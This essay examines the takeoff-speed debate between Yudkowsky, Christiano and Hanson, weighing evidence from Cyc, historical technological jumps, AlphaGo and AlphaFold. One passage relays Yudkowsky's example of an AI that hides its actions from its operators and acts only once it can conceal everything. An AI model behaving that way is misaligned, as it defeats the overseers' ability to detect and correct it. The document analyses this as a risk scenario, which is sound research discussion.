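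Yudkowsky finds it very plausible that AI will first become universal in a weak form, but he doubts that it will stay weak for long. Early humans first thought abstractly without being able to write computer code or do precise arithmetic, whereas a new universal AI could have both skills from training on huge datasets. Its developers could also give it a hundred times more compute. Christiano's trade-off shows that developers would want a weak version early, but it doesn't show that they would know how to build one. If universality requires an undiscovered idea, nobody could build even a poor version before someone has that idea, however much they spent.

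Later in the exchange, Christiano says the important question is whether people build the first version of something before or after it would be "a really really big deal". He answers that they usually build it somewhat before.

They tested this on Codex, an OpenAI program that had recently begun writing code from English descriptions. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano thought the first demonstration was almost useless, and predicted a long series of slightly better coding assistants that would greatly speed up programming before any takeoff. Coding assistants did later improve through many versions, which supports Christiano's prediction about coding. But Codex was an application of existing language models, so it wasn't much of a test of what happens after a new key insight.

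### Nineteen insights out of twenty

Christiano's basic case for a slow takeoff is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He concludes that somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that it will change the world almost as much. Yudkowsky accepts that there will be some kind of precursor, but he doesn't accept that it will have almost the same effect. He doubts that 19 out of 20 insights must bring 95% of the intelligence, or that 95% of the intelligence must bring 95% of the effect.

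His doubt about intelligence is correct if the parts multiply. In the 20-part example, the precursor has 5% of the final ability. A precursor can fall far short even when no part is missing. If each of the 20 parts is 95% as good as it should be, the system has 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the final ability. But such a system could still be very useful, and people would notice it. A dramatic jump requires one part of the precursor to be almost worthless.

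Yudkowsky gives different examples for the step from intelligence to effect. An AI that can conceal only 95% of what it is doing will expect its operators to catch it, so it does nothing suspicious, while an AI that can conceal everything is free to act. Designing a vaccine in an hour rather than a day makes little difference if most of the delay comes from approval and distribution. These may be good reasons to expect a sudden change in the world, but they don't require a sudden change in AI, because ability could rise smoothly and still cross a point where it starts to matter much more.

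*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the hypothetical example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it rises from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper, but in the year it rises from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The effects are sudden even though there is no discontinuity in ability and no key insight.

Yudkowsky also asks whether any company before Amazon had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much. He asks a similar question about Bitcoin and earlier cryptocurrencies. These examples depend on competition. If one online shop is slightly better than another, most customers may choose it, even though the other would have served them almost as well. The loser's small market value therefore doesn't show that its website hardly worked. Similarly, a leading AI company could take most of the market with a system only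 slightly better than its rival's.

### The nearly critical reactor

Yudkowsky also draws a comparison with nuclear fission. He points out that there was an almost critical reactor one hour before the first critical one, in a squash court at the University of Chicago. People had experimented with nuclear systems earlier too, but got hardly any net power from them.

The reason is the multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. At a factor of 0.999, a million neutrons fall to about 45 after 10,000 generations. At 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about superintelligence, uses the same comparison. It emphasises that the underlying physics doesn't change at a factor of 1, and that a little more uranium is enough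 to cross that threshold.

The uranium example shows that a small addition can have a large effect. It gives less support to the key insight argument, because adding a little more uranium isn't an insight. *Secret sauce for intelligence* distinguishes a "missing gear", which can be a minor final adjustment, from secret sauce, which is a big breakthrough. The last piece of uranium is a missing gear. Similarly, an AI system could cross a threshold because somebody made it three times larger, without discovering anything.

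The reactor also has feedback, since neutrons release more neutrons. Yudkowsky uses the figures 0.999 and 1.001 to discuss AI that improves itself, and the comparison makes sense there. A missing idea that only makes a system more useful has no multiplication factor. And the first critical reactor produced only about half a watt, because its builders deliberately kept the power low. Crossing the threshold made a much more powerful reactor possible, but they still had to build it. Less than two years later, they and their colleagues had started one at Hanford that was designed for 250 million watts.

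### What each side has to show

Yudkowsky complains that Christiano assumes smoothness by default throughout *Takeoff speeds*, not only in the part about evolution. He imagines an opposite essay that assumes a fast takeoff by default and finds possible faults in each argument for a slow one. The complaint is fair, because refuting arguments for a jump only leaves people with the expectation they started with, which still needs to be justified.

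*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* gives a reason to expect gradual progress by default. Most technologies combine many smaller inventions and work to some extent without a few of them. Each invention may go abruptly from failing to working, but the whole technology improves more smoothly. The essay describes two kinds of exception. Sometimes nothing works until every piece is in place, and sometimes so few people are trying that one group can make several breakthroughs in quick succession. It concludes that anyone predicting a jump needs a specific reason, but the burden of proof isn't huge because jumps have happened more than a few times.

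So the people who predict a jump have to make their case first. With so much effort going into AI, they can't easily argue that the missing part has been neglected. They have to give reasons to think that the best workaround for it is poor, that the new part will be nearly complete when it first appears, and that its first working form will run on the hardware companies already have. If these three conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance of a jump would be one in eight, even if a key insight certainly existed. But they probably aren't fully independent. A short, simple idea is probably both easier to get working at once and needs less computing power, so the true chance could be higher.

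People who expect gradual progress have to show that some precursor will be useful enough for people to notice and will come early enough for them to respond. Yudkowsky complains that *Takeoff speeds* slides from "before" to "5 years before", when the gap might be 5 days. AI Impacts argues that if an ideal AGI would be much smarter than a human, then humans already show that lesser general intelligences can function. But healthy humans all have the same basic parts, so they tell us little about a mind that lacks one.

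How quickly AI moves through the range of human ability offers some evidence. Christiano expected it to do so slowly on many tasks, and thought Yudkowsky's view implied a quick move from much worse than people to much better. Slow progress through that range on task after task would favour Christiano, but a defender of the key insight argument could reply that none of those tasks needed the missing insight. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

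Neither side can count the missing parts in advance. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* describes the film shows at SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference, in the 1980s and 1990s. Each year's films added something important that the previous year's had lacked, such as shadows or diffuse lighting. The author would marvel at how real an adventurer looked in torchlight, and a year later laugh at how cartoonish his hair had been.

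## Is intelligence instead an accumulation of many parts?

Realistic computer animation took a long list of separate additions, and some of the best-known AI researchers have thought that intelligence would too. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind is a society of "agents", each too simple to be intelligent on its own. He thought a mind's power comes from the great variety of these agents rather than from any single principle.

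His running example is a child building a tower of blocks using many mental agents, none of which has a concept of a tower. An agent called Builder only switches on three others, which start the tower, add blocks and determine when to stop. The agent that adds blocks switches on others that find a block, pick it up and put it in place, and those rely on agents for seeing, grasping and moving.

Minsky used the same approach to explain an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget. When somebody pours water from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one, most five-year-olds say there is now more water, while most seven-year-olds say the amount is the same. Minsky thought that younger children already have most of the skills they need, such as comparing heights and widths, and that older children add agents that manage those skills, for instance by ignoring height when comparing widths would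 give the opposite answer.

Minsky concluded that some of the most important steps in mental growth come from better management of skills a child already has. This makes his work harder to cite against a sudden jump, because one new way of managing old skills can make many of them far more useful.

### What happened to Cyc

Douglas Lenat made the most determined attempt to build a mind out of many pieces of knowledge. In the early 1980s he had written Eurisko, a program that searched for useful rules of thumb and could revise the rules it searched with. With Lenat's help, it designed fleets that won a national war-game championship two years running. Then its progress slowed, and Lenat decided this was because it had very little knowledge. He reasoned that the more knowledge a system has, the faster it can learn.

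Lenat started Cyc in 1984. His team used a formal language that a computer could reason with to write down everyday knowledge that people seldom state. Given that trees are plants and that plants eventually die, Cyc could work out that trees eventually die. The team divided the facts into contexts, so that Cyc could treat vampires as real in stories about Dracula but not elsewhere. Lenat planned to have facts entered by hand until Cyc had enough knowledge to read and ask questions, after which it would learn mostly by itself.

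*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints part of a 1993 reply by Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha to their reviewers. Lenat and Guha say that content is the bottleneck in AI, and that everything else in Cyc exists to support it. They changed the program only when some new piece of knowledge wouldn't fit.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2023 his company claimed 25 million rules, a hundred times as many, and people were still entering knowledge. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, went to see Cyc in 1994 with a long list of everyday questions. In the prepared demonstration, Cyc answered a request for a picture of someone relaxing with a photo of men in beachwear holding surfboards. It did much worse on the few of his own questions that Pratt had time to try.

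Cyc wasn't a complete failure. The company found customers, and people can check each step of Cyc's reasoning, which they can't do with a neural network. But in 2008 Hanson, who thought Cyc's knowledge base was spectacularly large, predicted that serious AI projects would import it if knowledge mattered anywhere near as much as Lenat believed. They didn't import it, and by 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format.

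That history is strong evidence against trying to build common sense by entering facts by hand, but much weaker evidence against Lenat's view that a mind has to know a great deal. The language models that overtook Cyc learned from far more text than his team could have entered.

### Hanson's case for content

Hanson calls a mind's general design its *architecture* and its particular knowledge its *content*. He expects future superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to content and computing power, and only slightly to new architecture. He debated Yudkowsky in person in 2011, and said in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the key issue was how "chunky", or large, the undiscovered insights about thinking are.

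Hanson has several reasons to expect AI to advance through small innovations. Research on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Innovations useful across many tasks are rarer and usually need many smaller ones to support them. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so Hanson expects it to need an unusually large number of these supporting innovations. He also reports that older AI researchers see most new architectures as rearrangements of old ones.

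Hanson's best example is Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used any of them. Yet the team didn't become radically more productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that a trip to the future to see modern software would have changed much. Engelbart already had the key insights but lacked the thousands of small ones that come from a large community of users and builders.

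Hanson also compares minds with cities. He estimated that New York and its surroundings accounted for over 30% of the value of all real estate in developed countries in 2002, so anyone who could design a second New York from scratch would make trillions. Nobody expects someone to suddenly discover a theory of cities that makes this possible, because cities work well when people get a great many details right. He thinks minds similarly have so many interdependent parts that nobody could safely redesign a whole mind at once.

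The comparison is good evidence that redesigning a mind would be hard. But interdependence also supports the missing-insight argument, because it suggests that a mind with one part missing may hardly work. Hanson's argument requires many parts that are each fairly useful on their own.

In 2011 Hanson criticized the word "intelligence" by imagining someone who discovers a grand theory of "betterness", uses it to become better at finding ways to be better, and soon improves everything in the world. The story is silly because "better" is only a word for whatever people want more of. No single property makes both a cup of tea and a bridge better. Hanson suspects that "intelligence" is likewise only a word for doing well at mental tasks, so there may be no powerful theory of it.

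One reader objected that nobody could have a general mechanism for betterness, whereas mental tasks might well share one. They all take in information and use it to choose an answer or an action, and animals do many of them with the same organ. So the parody shows that a single word for something is no evidence of a common mechanism, but not that intelligence lacks one.

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a later, longer list of Hanson's reasons. For example, Hanson says that high-level architecture has made only a modest difference to AI systems in sixty years of research, and that progress in algorithms seems to depend on progress in hardware. A reader complained that Hanson states such claims flatly when his sources often support them much more weakly, and Muehlhauser agreed.

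### Counting citations

Even if most innovation comes in small pieces, AI could be an exception, and in 2018 Hanson suggested a way to check. Yudkowsky had just cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, as evidence that AI advances in large lumps. Hanson replied that one large lump, like one huge earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how sizes are distributed. He would be more persuaded by two large lumps in a row or an unusual pattern of citations.

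Bigger advances generally get more citations. Some fields cite more than others, so researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. After that adjustment, citations in most fields follow nearly the same lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Filippo Radicchi and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the variance of those logarithms is about 1.3, which would give the most-cited 1% of papers about 12% of all citations.

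Hanson proposed testing whether machine learning advances in larger lumps than other fields by checking whether its top papers take an unusually large share of citations. He predicted that they wouldn't, but he didn't carry out the test. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that academic progress, measured by citations, isn't lumpy in any field.

Hanson acknowledged that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than on the size of its advance, though he thought this unlikely. If they did, the best paper of the year would get about the same share of citations in a field of breakthroughs as in a field of minor improvements. His readers added that companies keep some of their most valuable work secret, so it never appears in the citation counts.

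Another reader raised a bigger problem with using citations as evidence. Many small advances went into the first atomic bomb. None of them could have produced a nuclear explosion alone, but together they produced one of about 22 kilotons. Citation counts for the separate papers might have looked normal right up to the first test. The key insight argument is about what happens to a machine when the set of ideas is complete, and citations only measure how much each idea contributes to research.

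Both sides could agree that small insights vastly outnumber large ones and still disagree about which kind supplies most of the value. Hanson thinks the sizes of insights probably follow something like a power law, with many small ones and a few large ones. If the exponent is α, the largest 1% of insights supply 0.01^(1 − 1/α) of the total value. That is 10% when α is 2, but about 66% when α is 1.1.

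### Can a system learn the content by itself?

Yudkowsky agrees that a capable mind knows a lot, but he objects to treating the knowledge as the hard part. In a 2007 essay, *Artificial Addition*, he imagines people who can't work out how to build a calculator, so they give a computer separate facts such as "seven plus six is thirteen". Some of them decide that arithmetic is an enormous body of knowledge and that the machine needs more of it. They would need a trillion entries to add any two numbers below a million this way, while someone who understood addition could replace them all with a few lines of code.

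He made a harsher version of the complaint about Cyc in 2008. He said almost all of its knowledge was fake, and proposed replacing every English word in an AI program with a random string to see what the program could still do. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, would play exactly as before, while Cyc would be left with symbols connected to other symbols. Hanson replied that the same treatment would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation. That is a fair objection to the test, but a person, unlike Cyc, could still recognise an apple without its name.

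In 2011 Yudkowsky also noted that people trying to build AGI concentrated on architecture and shared little content, which suggested to him that they expected the gains to come from architecture. Hanson answered that most AI researchers spend their time collecting small insights, and that a few people's interest in architecture doesn't show that focusing on it works. He added that universities discourage big projects that combine a lot of content, because small changes to a large system are hard to publish. Both explanations are plausible, so researchers' behaviour is weak evidence about minds.

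Language models later supported part of each man's view. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 225 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 5,000 years to read that much. So content mattered a great deal, as Hanson had said, but nobody had to enter it by hand.

Needing a lot of knowledge would slow a jump to general AI if people had to enter it by hand. But if a new learning method can absorb an existing library, that library is an overhang and makes the jump larger. Hanson's strongest remaining point is that much human knowledge isn't in any library. People learn how to calm a crying baby or run a research team largely by doing it, and an AI system might have to learn such things slowly too.

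### Parts, ideas and steps

"Intelligence is many parts" can mean that a finished mind contains many parts, that people need many ideas to build one, or that progress towards building one comes in many small steps. People who defend this view often switch between these claims, but each can be true without the others.

A trained neural network can have far more parts than its builders had ideas. GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable numbers, and nobody chose any of them by hand. The programmer Andrej Karpathy has published code that trains a small model of the same family, with about 300 lines for the model and 300 for the training loop. The code depends on large software libraries and decades of earlier ideas, so its short length doesn't show that one insight was enough, but the method for producing the network is clearly far simpler than the network itself.

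The atomic bomb needed many ideas, but its explosive power came in one step. A method that depends on very few new ideas can improve in many small steps if people run it on slightly better hardware every year.

Only the claim about ideas contradicts the first premise of the key insight argument. The claim about steps contradicts the argument's conclusion, so it needs separate evidence. Minsky's agents and Cyc's millions of facts best illustrate the claim about parts, which contradicts neither the premise nor the conclusion.

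The same confusion affects a dispute about how to organise AI systems. *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) discusses a proposal by the researcher Eric Drexler to divide advanced AI into many separate services, each with a narrow task. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that deep learning usually works better when a single system learns a whole task than when engineers divide the task up. Hanson considered it a vast exaggeration to infer from this that much larger systems would have little internal structure. Both could be right, because a system trained as a whole can develop a lot of structure that no engineer designed.

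### Who predicted better?

In 2023 a reviewer went through the roughly 700 pages of the debate, looking for predictions that later events had tested. The reviewer asked which man's view would have left a believer more surprised. Six of the results bear on insight and accumulation:

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc promising? | Yes | Almost no chance | Yudkowsky |
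| Can AI systems share what they learn? | Yes, as designs become more alike | Only with great difficulty | Hanson |
| Will better algorithms spread between projects? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| How important is computing power? | Very | Much less than algorithms | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Yes | A good design can skip much of it | Unclear, perhaps slightly Hanson |
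| How many insights remain? | Many, mostly small | About ten, perhaps one or two | Depends on the interpretation |

The reviewer thought Hanson had done a little better overall, and gave heavy weight to computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. But from 2012 to 2020 the computing power used in machine learning doubled about every six months, and the reviewer thought nearly every doubling had been needed to improve results.

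Readers disputed several of the verdicts. One said that companies mostly train each new model from scratch and reuse very little, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. People can merge two networks by averaging their weights, but generally only if both began from the same partly trained network. Others pointed out that researchers had joined language models to image models.

Another reader thought the scoring was too kind to Hanson. This reader took Hanson's view to imply that each skill would need its own engineering, so one simple method shouldn't have worked across so many subjects. Yudkowsky has said much the same, and remembers telling Hanson that humans design cars without a part of the brain for car design. The reviewer searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" but couldn't find the car example.

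The reviewer leaned towards Hanson on the number of insights if the question was how much work remained before AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. A reader replied that the main difference was much more computing power, and that the first system to reach a new level often includes clumsy tricks that later ones can drop. The reader bet that within two or three years a system with very simple code would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency using at most two concrete insights that GPT-3 lacked.

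Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, partly tests that bet. It performed about as well as the original GPT-4. Meta's researchers deliberately used a standard design with minor changes, and they credited most of the improvement over earlier Llama models to better data and larger scale. This supports the reader's view about simple designs and Hanson's view about content and computing power. It doesn't settle the efficiency part of the bet, because the largest version used an enormous amount of computation.

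One reader defended Yudkowsky by imagining two shipments to 2008, one of modern AI chips and the other of the research papers that explain how to use them. The reader thought people would get pretty far with the papers alone. People in 2008 would at least have known which method to try, but GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so training GPT-3 on it would have taken roughly ten years.

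## How often has one insight made a technology jump?

Christiano's short answer to the secret sauce argument is that technology has rarely advanced that way. AI Impacts studied how rare sudden advances are in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which reached its final results in April 2020. It covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperatures at which materials lose all electrical resistance.

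The researchers were looking for jumps when they chose these trends. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says they collected about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, and then investigated some of those they could find data for. The share of their trends that jumped is therefore closer to an upper bound than to an estimate for technology in general.

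The researchers measure each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, then subtract the years that actually passed. For example, if a measure that has been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it makes a hundred years of progress and the jump is 95 years. They call a jump large if it is at least a hundred years, and robust if a researcher judges that it clearly breaks an established trend.

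*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, produced by 63 events. Of these jumps, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14 jumps, and 12 of the 38 trends studied (32%) had at least one of them. Grace concludes that large jumps are more common than she used to think, though still not that common.

### Where the ten largest breaks came from

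| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Unclear; it began a century of pyramid building |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A method from land reached across the ocean |
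| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Renewed funding and a heavier cable |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of an object | 227 | Demand for a weapon to frighten Parisians |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aeroplanes gained enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 | A new design theory and a very busy crossing |
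| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 | New physics and enormous investment |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 | Rockets gained enough range |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | A new class of materials |

Only the bomb and the superconductor clearly followed from a recent discovery in basic science, though the bridge drew partly on a new theory. Most of the other jumps happened because somebody funded an unusually ambitious project or because a known technology crossed a threshold. Grace lists as an open question whether jumps come mainly from insights.

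The missile shows how a threshold can produce a jump without a new idea. A missile that coasts most of the way across the Atlantic has to travel at around 7,000 knots, while the fastest aeroplane in the record had averaged 288. Rockets could improve a little every year, and the first one able to cross would still break the speed record by a huge margin. Anyone following both trends could have predicted the jump.

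The sizes of some jumps also depend heavily on how one draws the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of trend if one assumes ships had been growing by a steady percentage. But Royal Navy ships had been growing at an increasing rate, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

### Bombs, aeroplanes and superconductors

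Nuclear weapons are the best historical case for the key insight argument. AI Impacts' data put the best explosive at half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, around the year 800, and at 1.85 times its strength in 1942. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. If the earlier growth was a steady percentage, it was about 0.11% a year, and the bomb brought some 6,800 years of it at once. (A straight line through the same points would make it almost four million years.)

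In 1945, one aircraft could destroy far more with a nuclear weapon than with conventional explosives, but it is much less clear that the cost of an explosion fell sharply. Grace found no good evidence that early nuclear weapons were cheaper than conventional explosives for the same effect, though her estimates are very uncertain.

The atomic bomb also took years to build after the key insight. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists in several countries were discussing chain reactions within months. The first test came six and a half years after the discovery, and by then the United States had spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Most of that money went into producing uranium-235 and plutonium, because nobody had useful amounts of either when the insight came.

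The Wright brothers better fit the picture of a few people with an idea. They worked out how to control an aeroplane in all three directions, tested about 200 wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel, and spent around $1,000. Samuel Langley had $50,000 from the War Department, and his machine fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew. Yudkowsky thinks the Wrights knew a secret that others had missed.

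Christiano replies that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane was almost useless. It could do about 30 miles an hour, and its longest flight on the first day covered 852 feet. Grace calculates that if it had been able to cross the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ocean liner speeds. Aeroplanes then improved for 16 years before one made the crossing without stopping. Christiano also thinks so few people were working on flight because the first aeroplane would need much more work to become valuable.

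Whether the Wright brothers' aeroplane was a jump depends on the measure. Sustained, controlled flight in a powered aeroplane went from impossible to possible in a day, and the Wrights' ideas deserve much of the credit. Aeroplanes' usefulness for transport jumped only much later, because of greater range. The key insight argument requires a jump in usefulness, so the Wrights are a weaker example than they seem.

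Superconductors fall between the two. Between 1911 and 1973, researchers raised the highest known superconducting temperature from about 4 to 23 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Physicists thought the standard theory, from 1957, ruled out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at an IBM laboratory in Zurich, found it at about 35 kelvin in an unlikely material, a ceramic containing copper and oxygen. Within a year, others had found a related ceramic that superconducted at 93 kelvin.

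The rise in the record superconducting temperature from 35 to 93 kelvin equaled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year. The original discovery equaled only 26 years, and AI Impacts doesn't count it as a robust jump. That cruder version gave about a year's warning of the better material, which could also be cooled with liquid nitrogen, a far cheaper coolant than liquid helium. But the ceramics are brittle and hard to make into wire, and decades later most hospital scanners still used an older alloy cooled with helium.

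These cases fit Korzekwa's (2022) more general observation, in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, that the first version of a major technology is almost always terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't make enough to save the first patient. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception he knows of. Their builders worked in secret with very scarce material, so they solved many practical problems before testing anything.

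But a terrible first version may improve quickly. Before 1945, the intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years. After the invention of the laser in 1960, it doubled every six months for more than 15 years. Korzekwa didn't test his patterns statistically, and he thinks there's about a 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong. If this pattern is right, a new insight is more likely to speed up progress than to produce a finished product right away.

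Byrnes lists ideas that people could have had years before they did, such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. Bernard Sadow applied for his patent on a wheeled suitcase in 1970, long after both wheels and suitcases were common. The 2008 paper on Bitcoin combined cryptographic techniques that mostly dated from the 1990s or earlier. These examples are good evidence that a valuable idea can go unnoticed while everything it needs is already available. But they give little support for a sudden jump once someone has the idea, since Bitcoin was worth almost nothing for its first year.

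### What happened with algorithms

Progress in hardware and materials may be a bad guide to progress in algorithms. Grace's 2013 report, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, covered game playing, factoring large numbers, logic puzzles, scheduling and similar optimisation problems, physics simulation and machine learning. Chess programs had gained around 50 rating points a year for four decades, and the largest number anyone had factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades. The gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware. Most of the trends were fairly smooth from year to year.

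In 2021, Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson found a much less even pattern. Their paper *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* traced 113 families of algorithms through 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 papers. Each family is a set of methods for the same problem, such as sorting a list. About half the families had improved little or not at all since their early days, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in new ways. The average family had eight algorithms, only a couple of which had made it more efficient.

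The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Sherry and Thompson counted the steps an algorithm needs in the worst case, a number that one new method can cut by a factor of a million at once. Grace mostly measured the performance of whole programs, which combine many algorithms and run on hardware that improves every year. A huge gain in one part of a program makes little difference if the program spends most of its time on other parts.

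One of the largest gains began in 1977, when the mathematician Ulf Grenander wanted to find which run of consecutive numbers in a list has the largest sum. The obvious method takes about n³ steps for n numbers, and he got it down to n². Michael Shamos heard about the problem and found a faster method overnight. When Shamos described it at a seminar, the statistician Jay Kadane took about a minute to think of a method that needs only n steps. For a million numbers, that is a trillion times fewer steps than the obvious method takes. This is a clear example of a key insight, but only a few people had ever worked on the problem.

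### Go and protein folding

AI Impacts' collection has two trends from AI, chess and ImageNet, and neither contains a jump of ten years. ImageNet is a contest in labelling photographs, where the neural network AlexNet's success led much of the field to take up deep learning. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16.4% in 2012 using only the contest's own data. At the earlier rate of 2.4 points a year, that is about four years of progress in one, or a jump of three years, though two earlier results are too few to establish a trend.

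The collection doesn't include Go, although according to *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts had named it as a particularly important case to check. In 2013 Grace estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. (Go handicaps are measured in stones, the extra pieces a weaker player has on the board at the start.) When DeepMind tested AlphaGo in 2015, it gave the leading commercial program, Crazy Stone, a four-stone handicap and still won 77% of the games. That is over four years of progress at the old rate, and within months a stronger version beat the champion Lee Sedol.

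AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and combined them with a search method that Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had introduced in 2006. Networks that predicted expert moves had appeared in 2014, so the ingredients were public. DeepMind's figures allow a rough comparison between the effects of these ideas and the effects of hardware. On a machine with 8 GPUs, AlphaGo's rating was about 2,890, against 1,929 for Crazy Stone. Running it on 176 GPUs added only 250 points. With a single GPU, it was still about 250 points ahead of Crazy Stone.

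More hardware during play therefore can't explain most of the gap. But far more effort also went into AlphaGo. Coulom wrote Crazy Stone largely by himself, while the AlphaGo paper had 20 authors, and training one of AlphaGo's networks took about three weeks on 50 GPUs. A commenter on Nuño Sempere's essay *A prior for technological discontinuities* cites AlphaGo as a jump in investment rather than in technology. That seems too strong, since few companies could have bought the same result with the same money in 2010.

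AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, is better evidence that ideas can produce a jump. It learned by playing itself, without any human games. After three days of training, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0, while running on far less hardware. DeepMind found that using a newer type of network added more than 600 rating points, and that merging its two networks into one added about another 600. Training still took a lot of computation. At about 0.4 seconds a move, and assuming 200 moves a game, one machine would need over twelve years to play the 4.9 million training games one after another.

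Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero against Hanson that month, pointing out that people had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and that DeepMind got a stronger player by throwing all of it away and simplifying the design. Hanson questioned how much one large lump of progress could show. He also answered that computer science already has many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but doubted that it was anywhere near the last one AI would need. He added that programmers solve most real problems with complicated combinations of these tools.

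Hanson's reply concedes a lot, because if each new tool can overturn its own field in a few days, his view holds only if no single tool covers most intellectual work. Go also suited self-play unusually well, because its rules are exact and a computer can determine the winner. Yudkowsky expected that objection and doubted that the rest of the world would be so much harder to learn.

AlphaFold 2 was built for a problem outside games, predicting the shapes of proteins. Every two years, researchers enter a contest called CASP to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. For the hardest proteins, the best team's median score stayed around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018. At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a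 median score of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 across all the proteins in the contest.

The last step is an enormous break from the flat decade before DeepMind entered, but it is only about a year ahead of the trend from 2016 to 2018, which rises by about 9 points a year. That trend rests on just two data points, but a weaker version did come first, and everyone in the field saw it.

Many parts of AlphaFold 2's design were new, and when DeepMind removed its components one at a time, most removals reduced its accuracy only slightly. Training took a modest amount of computing power for a large company. It also relied on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring and publishing, which is an example of an overhang. DeepMind's investment mattered too. After the 2018 contest, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi estimated that DeepMind had made two contests'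 worth of progress in one, and asked why drug companies with so much at stake had done so little. But in 2021 a university group led by David Baker came fairly close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy within months of hearing an outline of how it worked. This suggests knowing what to build had been a large part of the difficulty.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. After reading a little about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the technologies. If a third of those were confirmed by closer study, about 8% of technologies would have a large and robust discontinuity at some point, which he rounds to 10%. The big discontinuities came an average of 88 years after the technology began or after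 1750, so he puts the chance at roughly 1% a year for a technology that ever has one.

| Comparison | Share with a jump |
|---|---|
| Trends that people suspected of jumping | 32% had a large, robust one |
| Technologies on a Wikipedia list | 24% had a big one; perhaps 10% a large, robust one |
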